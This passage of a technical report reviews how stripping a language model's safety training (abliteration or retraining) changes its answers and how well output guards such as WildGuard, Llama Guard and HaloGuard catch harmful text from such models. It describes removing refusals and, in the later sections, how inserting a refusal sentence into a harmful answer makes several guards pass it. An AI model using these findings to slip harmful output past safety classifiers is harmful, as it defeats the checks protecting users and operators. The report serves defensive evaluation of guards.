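The classifiers disagreed about the original models' answers, which matters for the same-guard standard. When an original model did answer a harmful prompt, the HarmBench classifier labelled the answer harmful 79.0% of the time, about as often as for the edited models. WildGuard labelled it harmful only 29.6% of the time, roughly half its rate for the edited models.

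Since WildGuard is a guard, it may recognise a stripped model's harmful answers more easily than the original's. That would narrow the 3.8-fold gap in the same-guard comparison. It is also possible that the originals answered only the mildest prompts and that WildGuard was right to pass most of those answers. Comparing the two versions only on prompts that both answered would help separate these explanations.

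### Warnings, omissions and detail

Abliteration does not necessarily remove a model's other cautious behaviour, such as adding disclaimers. Wuhrmann and colleagues studied this for the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, whose staff use language models to translate and summarise documents. They made 5,200 requests in German, French, Italian and English from 100 passages in public criminal rulings, most of them about sexual offences. The original Llama 3.3 70B refused 6.8% of the requests and added a disclaimer to 7.9%. After abliteration, it refused none but still added a disclaimer to 5.1%.

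The edit also made the summaries more explicit. An automatic judge rated 12.3% of the original model's summaries as sanitised, meaning that they left out or softened explicit details, compared with 3.7% after the edit. Wuhrmann and colleagues treat these figures with caution because their judges agreed only moderately on what counts as sanitised, the comparison relied on one judge, and summaries of different lengths leave out different amounts. But when the researchers read the summaries themselves, they found crucial details of offences that the original had left out and the abliterated version had kept.

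For a court this is an improvement, and translation quality fell by less than 0.1 on a five-point scale. But harmful compliance on HarmBench rose from 14.5% to 55.5%, and the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, fell from 71.5 to 64.4. General knowledge, measured by MMLU, fell by only 0.7 points.

Young's data also shows signs of leftover warnings. A list of 33 words and phrases typical of refusals matched 32.0% of the edited models' answers within the first 100 tokens, close to the 31.5% that WildGuard labeled as refusals. The list matched 39.9% of the full answers, so many of the matches came late in the text. About nine in ten of the answers that only the list counted as refusals matched on a word such as "illegal" or "harmful" and did not say that the model would not help. WildGuard labeled 0.6% of the answers from Gemma 4 31B edited with ARA as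 refusals, but the list matched 22.3% of them. Some of these words may belong to the harmful content itself, and Young did not validate how the matches were sorted. If many are real warnings, they matter for the choice of guard, because a disclaimer can mislead a guard about the text around it.

The edited models' responses to harmful prompts were longer mainly because they included fewer refusals, which are short. About 45% of their responses were non-refusals that reached the 512-token limit, compared with about 15% of the original models' responses. But when the original models did answer, they reached the limit more often, 78% of the time compared with 66% for the edited models. An output filter behind a stripped model will therefore have much more text to process, even if the individual answers are no longer than the original's would have been.

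The edited models are more forthcoming on borderline requests. WildGuard classified 4.3% to 22.3% of the original models' answers to Young's 350 harmless prompts as refusals, compared with 0.0% to 7.4% of the edited models' answers. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) studied how much safety training reduces models' usefulness to people who write in different languages. They gave borderline requests in six languages to four aligned models and their abliterated copies, and a language model judged which answer in each pair was more helpful. The judge and a native speaker chose the same answer 88 to 93% of the time when neither called a tie.

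Refusals explained most of the preference for the abliterated copies on the set closest to the boundary of what models refuse, but much less on two easier sets. When both versions answered, the most common reasons for preferring one answer were that it gave more usable steps and examples or covered the subject more fully. Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety training suppresses detail even when the model complies. In most of the model families, this made answers less useful by a larger margin in languages other than English, so removing the training would change those answers more. Qwen3 showed the opposite pattern.

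An abliterated copy is an imperfect stand-in for a model without safety training because the edit might damage some languages more than others. Yoon and colleagues found that the edit affected performance on ordinary tasks about equally across the languages. They also trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model that differed only in whether 20,000 of the training examples concerned safety. The judge preferred the copy without safety examples in 57.9% of the English comparisons, and preferred the abliterated copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in 57.4%. The loss of usefulness from safety training therefore does not seem to be a by-product of the edit.

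A stripped model's fuller, more practical answers could raise a guard's false-block rate, because a detailed answer to a harmless question about poisons or break-ins looks more like the harmful answers the guard was trained to block. The same detail might make answers to harmful requests easier to catch. Both effects are conjecture, because Yoon and colleagues did not run a guard on these answers.

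### Changes where nothing would be refused

The edit can also alter answers to requests that no model would decline. Fafuła had a Gemma 4 model, a Qwen3 model and an abliterated copy of each predict whether each of 60 stocks on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall in the coming week. All four models received the same analysts' briefs and debate for each stock in each of 18 weeks and made each prediction five times, for 21,600 decisions in total. They also had to state their confidence and write a short "confession" arguing against their own choice. None of the models refused, so any difference between a model and its copy was a side effect of the edit.

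Both abliterated models predicted a rise more often than their originals, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. Their confessions were also longer, by an average of 4.0 words for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. They used fewer words of risk and doubt, down from 3.7 to 2.7 per hundred words in Gemma and from 3.5 to 1.3 in Qwen, but more words such as "although" and "despite". Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen.

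The shift towards optimism is the most reliable of these results, because Fafuła had predicted it publicly before collecting the data. A second prediction, that the abliterated copies would less often report low confidence, failed because almost no answers from any model fell below the chosen cut-off. Fafuła finalised the list of doubt words only after collecting the data, and presents the findings on vocabulary and length as exploratory. The results also come from only two model families and one unusual task. Loss of ability probably does not explain the shift towards optimism, since the abliterated Qwen followed the instructions exactly as well as the original.

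A safety guard would pass nearly all of this, because excessive optimism about a share price doesn't fall under any category of harmful content. An operator who offers financial or medical advice would need a separate check for such changes, as they would for harmful advice given in answer to an ordinary question.

### Larger models and retrained models

The danger in an answer depends on what the model knows as well as on whether it complies. Dombrowski and colleagues estimated both for Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. They measured knowledge with WMDP, a set of harmless multiple-choice questions on subjects related to weapons, and compliance with their own dangerous requests. Their measure of effective dangerous capability is the product

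$$E = \text{accuracy on WMDP} \times \text{compliance rate}$$

Accuracy on biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Compliance rose from under 5% in most of the original models to as much as 95% after removal. Multiplying accuracy by compliance gives a score that, at 95% compliance, would be about 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest. Most of the originals scored below 0.05 whatever their size because they refused nearly everything, so testing only the originals doesn't show how much more accurate the larger models are.

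Dombrowski and colleagues call the difference between the original and the stripped version the safety gap, and it widened with model size in both families. The measure is only a proxy, since a model that picks the right option in a quiz may still be unable to write a working protocol. But the result suggests that a guard with the same miss rate would allow more expected harm from a larger stripped model, because each missed answer is more likely to be correct. A miss rate that an operator accepts for a 1-billion-parameter model may therefore be too high for one with 70 billion.

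Dombrowski and colleagues also compared the two ways of stripping a model. They abliterated the models they could and, separately, trained copies on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. On 100 harmless trivia questions, the abliterated models did about as well as the originals. The retrained models usually scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower, though the loss was smaller in larger models. The multiple-choice test had not shown this loss, which is a good reason to include open-ended questions when measuring accuracy.

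Retrained models may also differ in tone. Abliteration gives a model no new answers to imitate, so its tendency to add warnings can survive, as it did in the courts study. Retraining does provide examples, and the model will probably leave out warnings if the examples do, but may reproduce any they contain. None of these studies counted disclaimers before and after retraining, so an operator using a model such as Dolphin would need to count them.

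### What a guard would meet

The table lists how the answers a guard checks are likely to change when someone replaces the aligned model with a stripped one. "Measured" means that a study compared the two versions directly, though sometimes for only one or two models.

| Change | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful answers, in amounts that vary with the copy | Measured | Young; Wuhrmann and colleagues |
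| More text to read, because fewer answers are short refusals | Measured | Young |
| More answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous | Measured | Young |
| Disclaimers that persist after abliteration | Measured in one Llama model | Wuhrmann and colleagues |
| More explicit detail in summaries of violent or sexual material | Measured, with weak agreement between judges | Wuhrmann and colleagues |
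| More usable and complete answers to borderline requests | Measured by automatic judges | Yoon and colleagues |
| More optimism and fewer words of doubt | Measured on one task in two families | Fafuła |
| More accurate help with dangerous requests from larger models | Inferred from separate tests of knowledge and compliance | Dombrowski and colleagues |
| Harmful answers that are easier to recognise than the original's | Inferred from WildGuard's labels | Young |
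| More false blocks on harmless but sensitive answers | Inferred from the extra detail | Yoon and colleagues |
| Fewer warnings from models retrained to comply | Inferred from how retraining works | No direct measurement |

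## Choosing a guard by the answers it was trained on

A classifier is usually most accurate on text that resembles its training data. A difference between the two, called distribution shift, can lower accuracy without any visible sign. A stripped model's answers would therefore be unfamiliar to a guard trained only on aligned models' answers. At least two widely compared guards, WildGuard and HaloGuard 2.0, were not trained that way, despite the common claim that all guards are, and the original Llama Guard may not have been either.

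### Who wrote the training answers

A developer who trains an output filter needs thousands of harmful answers, and a model that refuses harmful requests is a poor source of them. Developers usually get these answers from a model with weak safety training, an ordinary model instructed to comply, or an uncensored model.

For Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues took the opening prompts from conversations Anthropic had collected for harmlessness research. One internal version of Llama wrote all the answers, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's testers labelled 7,447 of the 13,997 answers unsafe but only 6,769 of the prompts, so at least 678 prompts they considered safe got an unsafe answer. Inan and colleagues do not say how much safety training this Llama had, but a well-aligned model is unlikely to have produced so many unsafe answers unless someone had instructed it to.

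Nvidia trained its Aegis guards on answers from Mistral 7B, according to Liu and colleagues. The Mistral 7B models refuse relatively little. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) gave prompts from four safety datasets to a later version of Mistral 7B. WildGuard labelled 37% of its answers harmful, compared with 4% for Llama 3 8B.

WildGuard's training answers came from a wider range of models. For *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) sent their prompts to eight models with an added instruction to refuse or comply. Five were ordinary chat models: OLMo 7B, GPT-3.5, Vicuna 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The other three were from Hartford's uncensored Dolphin series, built on Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral. GPT-4 then labelled the answers, and the researchers reclassified any that did not match the instruction. Aligned models often refuse a harmful request even when told to comply, so the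 Dolphin models probably wrote a disproportionate share of the harmful answers.

This process supplied 35,642 of WildGuard's training answers. GPT-4 wrote another 2,334 to correct mistakes an early version of the classifier made, mostly on answers that complied but included warnings or caveats. Abliterated models often give such answers, since they may keep many of the original model's disclaimers.

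Lenin and colleagues used models they do not name to write the training answers for HaloGuard 2.0. Aligned models wrote refusals, partial answers and hedged answers, while models with "reduced safety tuning" wrote the harmful answers that complied with the request. The first round of training used 478,532 answers, 30% of them unsafe.

Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, was trained on more than 1.19 million samples, about 59% of them answers. Lenin and colleagues describe the data as a mixture of collected and synthetic text but do not identify the models that wrote it, so an operator cannot judge from their comparison how similar a stripped model's answers would be to this guard's training data.

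| Guard | Writers of the safe answers | Writers of the harmful answers | Likely effect behind a stripped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | One internal Llama model | The same model | Knows compliant answers, but in one model's style |
| Aegis | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B | Knows a weakly aligned model's answers, again in one style |
| WildGuard | Eight models, three of them Dolphin, plus GPT-4 | The same models | Closest known match, above all for models like Dolphin |
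| HaloGuard 2.0 | Aligned models for refusals and hedged answers | Models with reduced safety training | Knows uncensored harmful answers, but may confuse style with harm |
| Qwen3Guard | Not identified | Not identified | Unknown |

A guard can confuse style with harm when different models write the safe and the harmful examples, because it can get the right label in training by recognising which model wrote the answer. Lenin and colleagues had this problem with an early set of corrective examples, where different models wrote the safe and the harmful answer to the same request. The guard became far better at telling such pairs apart, but its average F1 on six public benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. They attribute part of the gap between these two results to writing style, and in the final set one model wrote both answers in each pair.

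A stripped generator writes all of a service's answers, so a guard that associates an uncensored model's style with harm could block many harmless ones. An abliterated model might cause the opposite error, because its harmful answers may still resemble the style of the aligned original, which would have appeared mostly in safe examples in the guard's training data. Both effects are conjecture, because Lenin and colleagues report their results by benchmark, not by generator. WildGuard's training should reduce both risks, since its researchers asked the same models for both refusals and compliant answers to harmless as well as harmful prompts.

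### How much the generator changes a guard's scores

Liu and colleagues published the fullest comparison across generators in 2024 and revised it in 2025, but it is now somewhat dated because newer guards have replaced most of the nine they tested. They took 540 answers that ten chat models had given to disguised harmful prompts from HarmBench, and scored each guard separately on each model's answers. None of the ten was a stripped model. The table shows seven of the guards, and each mean is a simple average of the guard's ten F1 scores.

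| Guard | Source of training answers | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Internal Llama | 44.4 (Llama 2) | 74.6 (Koala) | 62.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Internal Llama | 60.0 (Llama 2) | 91.2 (Starling) | 79.9 |
| Aegis Defensive | Mistral | 31.2 (Llama 2) | 89.3 (Zephyr) | 68.0 |
| Aegis Permissive | Mistral | 33.3 (Llama 2) | 83.3 (Starling) | 66.7 |
| WildGuard | Eight models and GPT-4 | 80.0 (Llama 2) | 94.5 (Zephyr) | 87.4 |
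| HarmBench classifier (Llama) | Several models | 70.6 (Llama 2) | 100.0 (Qwen) | 89.2 |
| HarmBench classifier (Mistral) | Several models | 80.0 (Llama 2) | 100.0 (Qwen) | 89.6 |

The three guards with the most varied training answers had the highest means and mostly the smallest drops. Liu and colleagues infer that variety helped these guards generalise. That is plausible, but they did not train two guards that differed only in variety, and there are other possible explanations. HarmBench's developers had used these same answers as a validation set while training the Llama version of their classifier. That version was much less well calibrated on other answers. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a guard's confidence and its accuracy, was 15.1% on answers to HarmBench's plain prompts but 52.5% on WildGuardTest.

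WildGuard did not have that advantage, so its result is better evidence that variety helps. But it was also trained on about 38,000 labelled answers, compared with roughly 10,500 for the first Llama Guard, and many of its training prompts were disguised the way these test prompts were. Any of these differences could have helped.

Eight of the nine guards scored lowest on Llama 2's answers, but they may not have missed more of its harmful answers. Llama 2 had strong safety training and probably gave few harmful answers, and F1 falls as harmful answers become rarer. Suppose a guard catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If half of a model's answers are harmful, the guard's F1 is 84. If only one in ten is harmful, its F1 is 59, because false alarms now outnumber the harmful answers it catches. A drop that large would account for most of the difference between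 Llama Guard 3's scores on Llama 2 and Starling.

The same arithmetic would make a guard look better after a switch to a stripped model, which gives more harmful answers. The guard's F1 could rise by 20 points without it catching a larger share of those answers. Comparisons across generators should therefore use miss and false-block rates.

The samples were also small, at 33 to 69 answers per generator, so the differences between neighbouring scores in the study mean little. If seven of Llama 2's 69 answers were harmful, for example, one more miss would lower a guard's recall by 14 percentage points.

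ECE also varied with the generator. Llama Guard's ranged from 10.5% on Llama 2's answers to 49.4% on Solar's, and WildGuard's from 9.2% on Qwen's to 37.3% on Koala's. Varied training data had therefore not made WildGuard's confidence dependable. Llama Guard had its worst F1 and its best ECE on Llama 2's answers. This makes sense if most of those answers were refusals, which the guard could label safe with justified confidence. ECE gives these easy refusals as much weight as harmful answers, so a good ECE on an aligned model's answers is weak evidence that the guard's confidence is reliable on a stripped model's.

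More recently, Fang and colleagues needed a guard to measure how often models gave harmful answers, so they compared WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 on the same answers from four generators. The table shows where the choice of guard matters most. It gives the share of answers that each guard labelled harmful, averaged over prompts from four safety datasets.

| Generator | WildGuard | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
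| OLMo 2 7B | 0.60% | 0.56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.73% | 2.70% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.39% | 12.87% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.25% | 23.60% |

The guards differed by about one point or less on the first three models and by almost 14 points on Mistral. On BeaverTails prompts, WildGuard labelled 31.4% of Mistral's answers harmful and Llama Guard 3 labelled 8.9%. Fang and colleagues call the trends consistent, which is fair because their purpose was to rank models by safety. But an operator has to decide whether to block each answer, and the two guards would block very different numbers of Mistral's answers.

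No one labelled these answers by hand, so the disagreement could come from misses by Llama Guard 3, false alarms by WildGuard, or both. Tests with human labels suggest that misses by Llama Guard 3 account for a large part of it. Lenin and colleagues collected scores on BeaverTails answers by other models, where Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of 67.9 and WildGuard 84.4. On SafeRLHF, a related set, the scores are 45.2 and 64.2. Llama Guard 3's definition of harm may also be narrower than that of the people who labelled those sets.

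With a generator like OLMo 2, which hardly ever gives a harmful answer, the choice between these guards makes little difference to what users see. Mistral 7B is the closest of the four generators to a stripped model, though it isn't one, and it is the one where the guards' results differ.

Retrieved documents can also change a guard's verdict, more often for some generators than for others. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* tested five output guards and found that between 5% and 15% of verdicts changed, with an average of 8.4%. In a manual check of 150 changed verdicts, 64% had gone from right to wrong. The paper calls the reason for the differences between generators an open problem. All eight generators were ordinary chat models, so the rate for a model stripped of its safety training is unknown. The operator of a service that retrieves documents can avoid this source of error by showing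 the guard only the user's question and the answer, or else include the documents when testing the guard.

### Current guards on public benchmarks

Lenin and colleagues compiled the most recent broad comparison in 2026. It covers how well guards classify English responses on six benchmarks. The table gives F1 scores for nine of the guards.

| Guard | Parameters | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest-Response | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardTest | Average |
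|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8B | 96.4 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 85.4 | 83.5 | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 4B | 86.7 | 69.8 | 86.6 | 92.7 | 86.1 | 79.5 | 83.6 |
| Shieldstral | 3B | 87.0 | 62.0 | 85.0 | 93.5 | 87.2 | 80.4 | 82.5 |
| WildGuard | 7B | 86.3 | 64.2 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 83.2 | 75.4 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 4B | 84.3 | 67.6 | 86.0 | 88.5 | 83.1 | 76.4 | 81.0 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 20B | 88.2 | 63.8 | 83.8 | 93.8 | 75.2 | 80.7 | 80.9 |
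| Nemotron 3.5 Safety | 4B | 85.3 | 63.2 | 83.3 | 86.9 | 84.9 | 77.6 | 80.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8B | 84.5 | 45.2 | 67.9 | 89.8 | 66.1 | 69.5 | 70.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 83.3 | 42.5 | 68.6 | 88.9 | 63.7 | 66.4 | 68.9 |

HaloGuard 2.0 has the highest average by less than a tenth of a point, and only because of one benchmark, SafeRLHF. Without it, HaloGuard's average would be 84.0, behind Shieldstral at 86.6, Qwen3Guard-Gen at 86.3 and WildGuard at 84.8. Its developers also chose its decision thresholds on these benchmarks and built its corrective training examples around its errors on them. When they chose the thresholds on one half of each benchmark and tested on the other, the average fell only to 83.3, but the corrective examples could still have raised that score. The developers took the other guards' scores from two earlier reports, so differences of a point or two may come from how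 each team ran its tests.

HaloGuard 2.0 is nevertheless impressive for its size. Like Qwen3Guard-Stream, it judges an answer while the generator is still writing it. The other guards in the table judge the finished answer.

For a model whose safety training has been removed, a guard's average score matters less than which models wrote the benchmark answers. WildGuardTest is the only one of the six benchmarks known to include answers from uncensored models. Rao and colleagues set aside 1,725 of their synthetic prompts and answers for it, so its answers come from the same pool of models as WildGuard's training data, including the three Dolphin variants. Shieldstral, GPT-OSS-Safeguard and Qwen3Guard-Gen all score higher on it than WildGuard, even though this overlap might be expected to favor WildGuard.

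BeaverTails and SafeRLHF contain answers from Alpaca models, according to Liu and colleagues. Alpaca models are early versions of Llama that developers trained to follow instructions, with little attention to safety. Over half of the answers in both sets are unsafe, so the sets test guards on compliant models, although these models are small and old. HarmBench's answers come from various chat models under attack. Lenin and colleagues do not identify which models wrote the answers in Aegis 2.0 or XSTest-Response.

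None of the models named as generators for these benchmarks is abliterated. The Dolphin models lost their refusals through further training, so even WildGuardTest is only an indirect test for anyone serving an abliterated Gemma or Qwen. The open models that generated its answers also have only seven or eight billion parameters. A newer model with 30 or 70 billion parameters and its safety training removed would probably write longer and more competent answers.

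HaloGuard 2.0 does worst on WildGuardTest, the source of its 30.1% miss rate and 4.9% false-block rate. Thirteen of the 17 other guards in the full comparison have a higher F1 there. The benchmark differs from the others in several ways, so the low score doesn't show that the Dolphin models' answers are unusually hard to catch. Only 16.7% of WildGuardTest's answers are harmful, compared with half of HarmBench's. With the same miss and false-block rates on a set that was half harmful, HaloGuard's F1 would be about 80 instead of 71.9. The smaller share of harmful answers accounts for a third of the gap between HaloGuard's scores on the two benchmarks, and the higher miss rate accounts for most of the rest.

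Part of that miss rate may come from the labels. Three people judged whether each answer in WildGuardTest was harmful, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When people disagree this often, even a very good guard will appear to make mistakes. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 benchmark errors by an intermediate version of their guard and judged 67% to be real mistakes. They attributed 19% to wrong labels and 18% to differences over what counts as harmful, with some errors in more than one group.

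Fang and colleagues added answers labelled safe in the BeaverTails training set to the data for further training of several models, hoping to preserve their refusals. Llama 3's rate of harmful answers was 31.6% after this training, compared with 6.3% after the same training without the BeaverTails answers. Fang and colleagues suspect that low-quality or noisy examples caused the increase. If the test set has similar flaws, some of the 18.3% of BeaverTails answers that are labelled safe but flagged by HaloGuard 2.0 may be harmful.

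### Making the choice

The best reason to choose a guard is that it does well on the stripped model's own answers. Results from Liu and colleagues and from Fang and colleagues support this, since the same guards performed differently on different generators. An operator can limit the labelling by running two candidate guards on the same answers and having people label only the answers on which the guards disagree. Where the guards agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those answers cannot change which one makes fewer errors. If 1,000 answers divided the guards as Mistral's answers did, people would need to label at least 137 of them. To learn the actual miss rate, the operator would also have to label a sample of the answers that both guards passed.

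Published results are still useful for deciding which guards to try. For a model like Dolphin, WildGuardTest scores deserve the most weight, and HarmBench scores deserve less because most current guards are within a few points of one another there. Qwen3Guard-Gen and Shieldstral are sensible candidates for an English-language service, given their WildGuardTest scores. WildGuard is worth including because it is the guard whose training data is known to include answers from a stripped model. HaloGuard 2.0 suits an operator who needs a small guard that can stop an answer midway, if its miss rate on the operator's own model is acceptable.

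Trial results should count for more than the origin of the training answers, so a guard that catches more harm in a trial is a better choice than one with an ideal training set. It makes sense to prefer a guard trained on answers from many generators, including uncensored ones, that each wrote both safe and harmful answers. But the evidence for variety comes from one small study without a controlled comparison, and the evidence about style comes from one developer's experience.

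The evidence for training on answers that contain warnings or partial refusals is somewhat firmer. Rao and colleagues added such answers because their early classifier got them wrong. Lenin and colleagues found that a harmful answer could get past an earlier version of their guard if it began with one sentence of refusal, so they added training answers that refuse and then comply. Abliterated models can produce such answers without being asked to, so a trial should include some.

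A guard that does well in English can be unsuitable for other languages. In the comparison by Lenin and colleagues, WildGuard averages 81.4 on the English benchmarks but 63.5 on a set of answers in 17 languages. Qwen3Guard-Gen scores 78.1 on the multilingual set, and a separate multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 scores 83.1. That version still misses 22.2% of harmful answers in Hindi, compared with 4.6% in English.

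An operator who wants to set their own rules may prefer Shieldstral, GPT-OSS-Safeguard or Nemotron, which accept a written policy each time they run. The freedom to set rules is one of the main arguments for using a stripped model, but a guard that accepts a written policy may still fail to recognise kinds of harm that were missing from its training data.

An input filter reads only the user's request, so the operator can choose it separately, without considering who wrote the training answers. HaloGuard 1.0, an input guard from the developers of HaloGuard 2.0, has an average F1 of 92.1 on seven sets of prompts in its larger version and 90.9 in its smaller one, compared with 85.8 for WildGuard. On WildGuardTest, the smaller HaloGuard 1.0 scores 95.9 on requests, while HaloGuard 2.0 scores 71.9 on answers. The two tasks have different labels, but a gap this wide suggests that an operator should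 put most of the testing effort into the output filter.

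## Testing whether the guard reads the answer

A guard can score well in training by relying on a feature of the training examples that nearly always goes with one label, but it then fails on examples where the feature and the label don't go together. Machine-learning researchers call this reliance a shortcut. Output filters are prone to two shortcuts: treating refusal wording as a sign that an answer is safe, and labelling an answer by the request that prompted it.

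Both shortcuts do little harm behind an aligned model that refuses most harmful requests. Those refusals are safe, and the user loses nothing if the guard blocks one because the request looked bad. A stripped model may warn the user and then comply, and it gives both harmful and harmless answers to alarming requests, so the shortcuts fail on more of its answers.

### Refusal wording as a sign of safety

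In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) looked for the first shortcut in guards' training data. WildGuardMix, the training set for WildGuard, contains 21,286 answers to harmful requests. Half of them, 10,651, are refusals. All of these are labelled "harmless", and none combines refusal wording with harmful content. Of the other 10,635 answers, 78% are harmful. A guard could therefore label 89% of the answers correctly just by checking whether they contain a refusal. In GR-Train, the training set for the GuardReasoner family of guards, only 114 of the 19,750 refusals are harmful.

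This is a fault in the labelled data as a whole, even if every label is correct. Rao and colleagues had added harmful answers with warnings and caveats to WildGuard's training data, but adding a warning is not the same as refusing the request, so these examples didn't fill the gap.

To check whether guards had learned the shortcut, Feng and colleagues tested nine guards from six families on the harmful answers in WildGuardTest and the Aegis 2.0 test set. They inserted a refusal sentence at the start, middle or end of each answer and left everything else unchanged. They tried three refusal sentences and counted a detection failure if at least one changed a correct "harmful" verdict to "harmless". As a control, they inserted three sentences that were not refusals, including a fact about geography.

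The table gives the share of WildGuardTest's 282 harmful answers on which each guard failed when the sentence came at the start. The last column shows the result after a repair.

| Guard | Training data | Refusal sentences | Control sentences | Refusal sentences, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
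| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% | 8.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Not published | 18.1% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Not published | 6.4% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Not published | 8.9% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Not published | 6.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis 2.0 | 5.6% | 5.3% | Not attempted |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis 2.0 | 4.9% | 3.6% | Not attempted |

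WildGuard caught 67.4% of the unaltered answers. One of the three sentences accounted for all of its failures, so adding that sentence alone would cut its recall to about 30%.

The two guards trained on Aegis 2.0 data failed barely more often with refusal sentences than with the controls. Nvidia's researchers had added 5,200 safe answers to that dataset, many of which offer other help, explain the danger or change the subject instead of refusing. The result is good evidence that the training data causes the shortcut, but not proof, because nobody has trained two guards that differ only in whether their data includes such answers. The Aegis-trained guards were no better than the others at catching unaltered harmful answers, with recall of 71.3% and 64.9%.

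The sentence also misled guards when it came at the end of the answer, so an operator who checks only how answers begin would miss these cases. Averaged over the seven guards not trained on Aegis 2.0 data, the failure rate on the Aegis 2.0 test set was 20.4% with the sentence at the start and 25.3% at the end. WildGuard's failure rate with the sentence at the end was 59.4%.

### Models that warn and then comply

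Abliterated models often keep their disclaimers, so the size of the problem depends partly on whether warnings affect guards the way refusals do. WildGuard failed more often as the inserted sentence came closer to a complete refusal. A bare apology caused failures on 7.1% of the harmful answers, and an apology followed by a full refusal caused failures on 37.7%.

One control sentence mentions safety without declining, much like a mild warning. It caused WildGuard to fail on only 0.7% of answers. Qwen3Guard 8B failed on 3.9%, compared with 0.7% for the geographical fact and between 0.4% and 4.6% for the individual refusal sentences. WildGuard therefore seems to respond mainly to refusal, while the larger Qwen3Guard may respond weakly to any mention of safety.

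No published study appears to have measured how often guards miss a stripped model's own answers of this kind. Feng and colleagues inserted their sentences into existing benchmark answers. Wuhrmann and colleagues counted disclaimers in an abliterated model's work for a court, but did not test a guard on them.

An operator can still roughly estimate the rise in the miss rate by multiplying the share of harmful answers that contain the wording by the guard's failure rate on that wording. If one harmful answer in ten contained a complete refusal, WildGuard's miss rate would rise by about 3.8 percentage points, but if two in ten contained only a mild warning, it would rise by less than 0.2 points. Operators should therefore count refusals and warnings separately.

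The shortcut may also have affected some measurements of the models themselves. In Young's study, WildGuard labelled far fewer of the original models' non-refusing answers as harmful than the HarmBench classifier did. One untested explanation is that the original models hedged more when they did answer, and WildGuard labelled those answers safe because of the hedging. If so, the original models are more harmful than WildGuard's labels suggest, and a break-even recall based on those labels is too strict.

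### Removing the refusal shortcut

The repair switches off parts of the guard without retraining it. Feng and colleagues froze the guard's weights and learned an on-off switch for each of its small processing units (attention heads and neurons). For most guards they used 300 examples in which a refusal sentence had changed the verdict, plus 150 ordinary refusals and compliant answers. The switches had to split the units into one group that still gave the correct verdicts and another that reproduced the mistaken ones. The researchers then permanently set the second group's weights to zero, which removed 0.7% to 8.6% of the units, depending on the guard, and added no computation when the guard runs.

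On WildGuardTest, the repair cut the mean failure rate across seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4% when the sentence was at the start of the answer. Mean recall on unaltered answers rose from 71.6% to 76.7%, and mean F1 fell by only 0.3 points. The repair also worked when the sentence was elsewhere in the answer, and on BeaverTails, which was not used to build it.

However, the researchers tested the repaired guards with the same three sentences they had used to make the repair. Other wordings had also misled guards before the repair, and one made Qwen3Guard 8B fail on 8.2% of answers, more than any of the three did. An operator who applies the repair should check it against the phrases their own generator uses.

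### Judging the answer by the request

The second shortcut appeared while Lenin and colleagues were building HaloGuard 2.0, which scores an answer piece by piece as the generator writes it. Their first training set contained 144,721 unsafe answers. Only 3,122 (2.2%) had any safe text before the harm began, because models with reduced safety training tend to start answering at once. The guard therefore had to learn to output "unsafe" at the first word of nearly every unsafe answer, when it had received little besides the request.

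The test used 332 matched pairs. Each pair contained the same request twice, once with a safe answer and once with an unsafe one, so the two differed only in the answer. The harm in the unsafe answers began partway through. The guard got 13.9% of the pairs right, flagging only the unsafe answer. It flagged both answers in 45.8% of pairs and neither in 40.4%.

The guard never flagged only the safe answer in a pair. Lenin and colleagues take this as a sign that it was judging what the two answers had in common, and the flag rates support that reading. The guard flagged 59.7% of the unsafe answers and 45.8% of the safe ones. If its verdicts on the two answers in a pair had been independent, it would have flagged only the unsafe answer in about 32% of pairs and only the safe answer in about 18%.

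The answers also shared a topic and vocabulary, so the test alone does not show that the guard was reacting to the request. The timing of the verdicts is more direct evidence. On the unsafe answers, the guard's first alarm came a median of 40 tokens before the unsafe content began. In an intermediate version, the average score at the first token was 0.59 for safe answers that the guard later flagged and 0.24 for those it passed.

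Other guards have the same weakness to different degrees. *Safety Reconstructed* paired each of 250 safe answers first with a safe request and then with an unsafe one. The table shows how much the share of answers flagged as unsafe rose when only the request changed.

| Guard | Rise in answers flagged, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 42.4 |
| WildGuard | 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.8 |
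| Granite Guardian | 14.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 13.2 |
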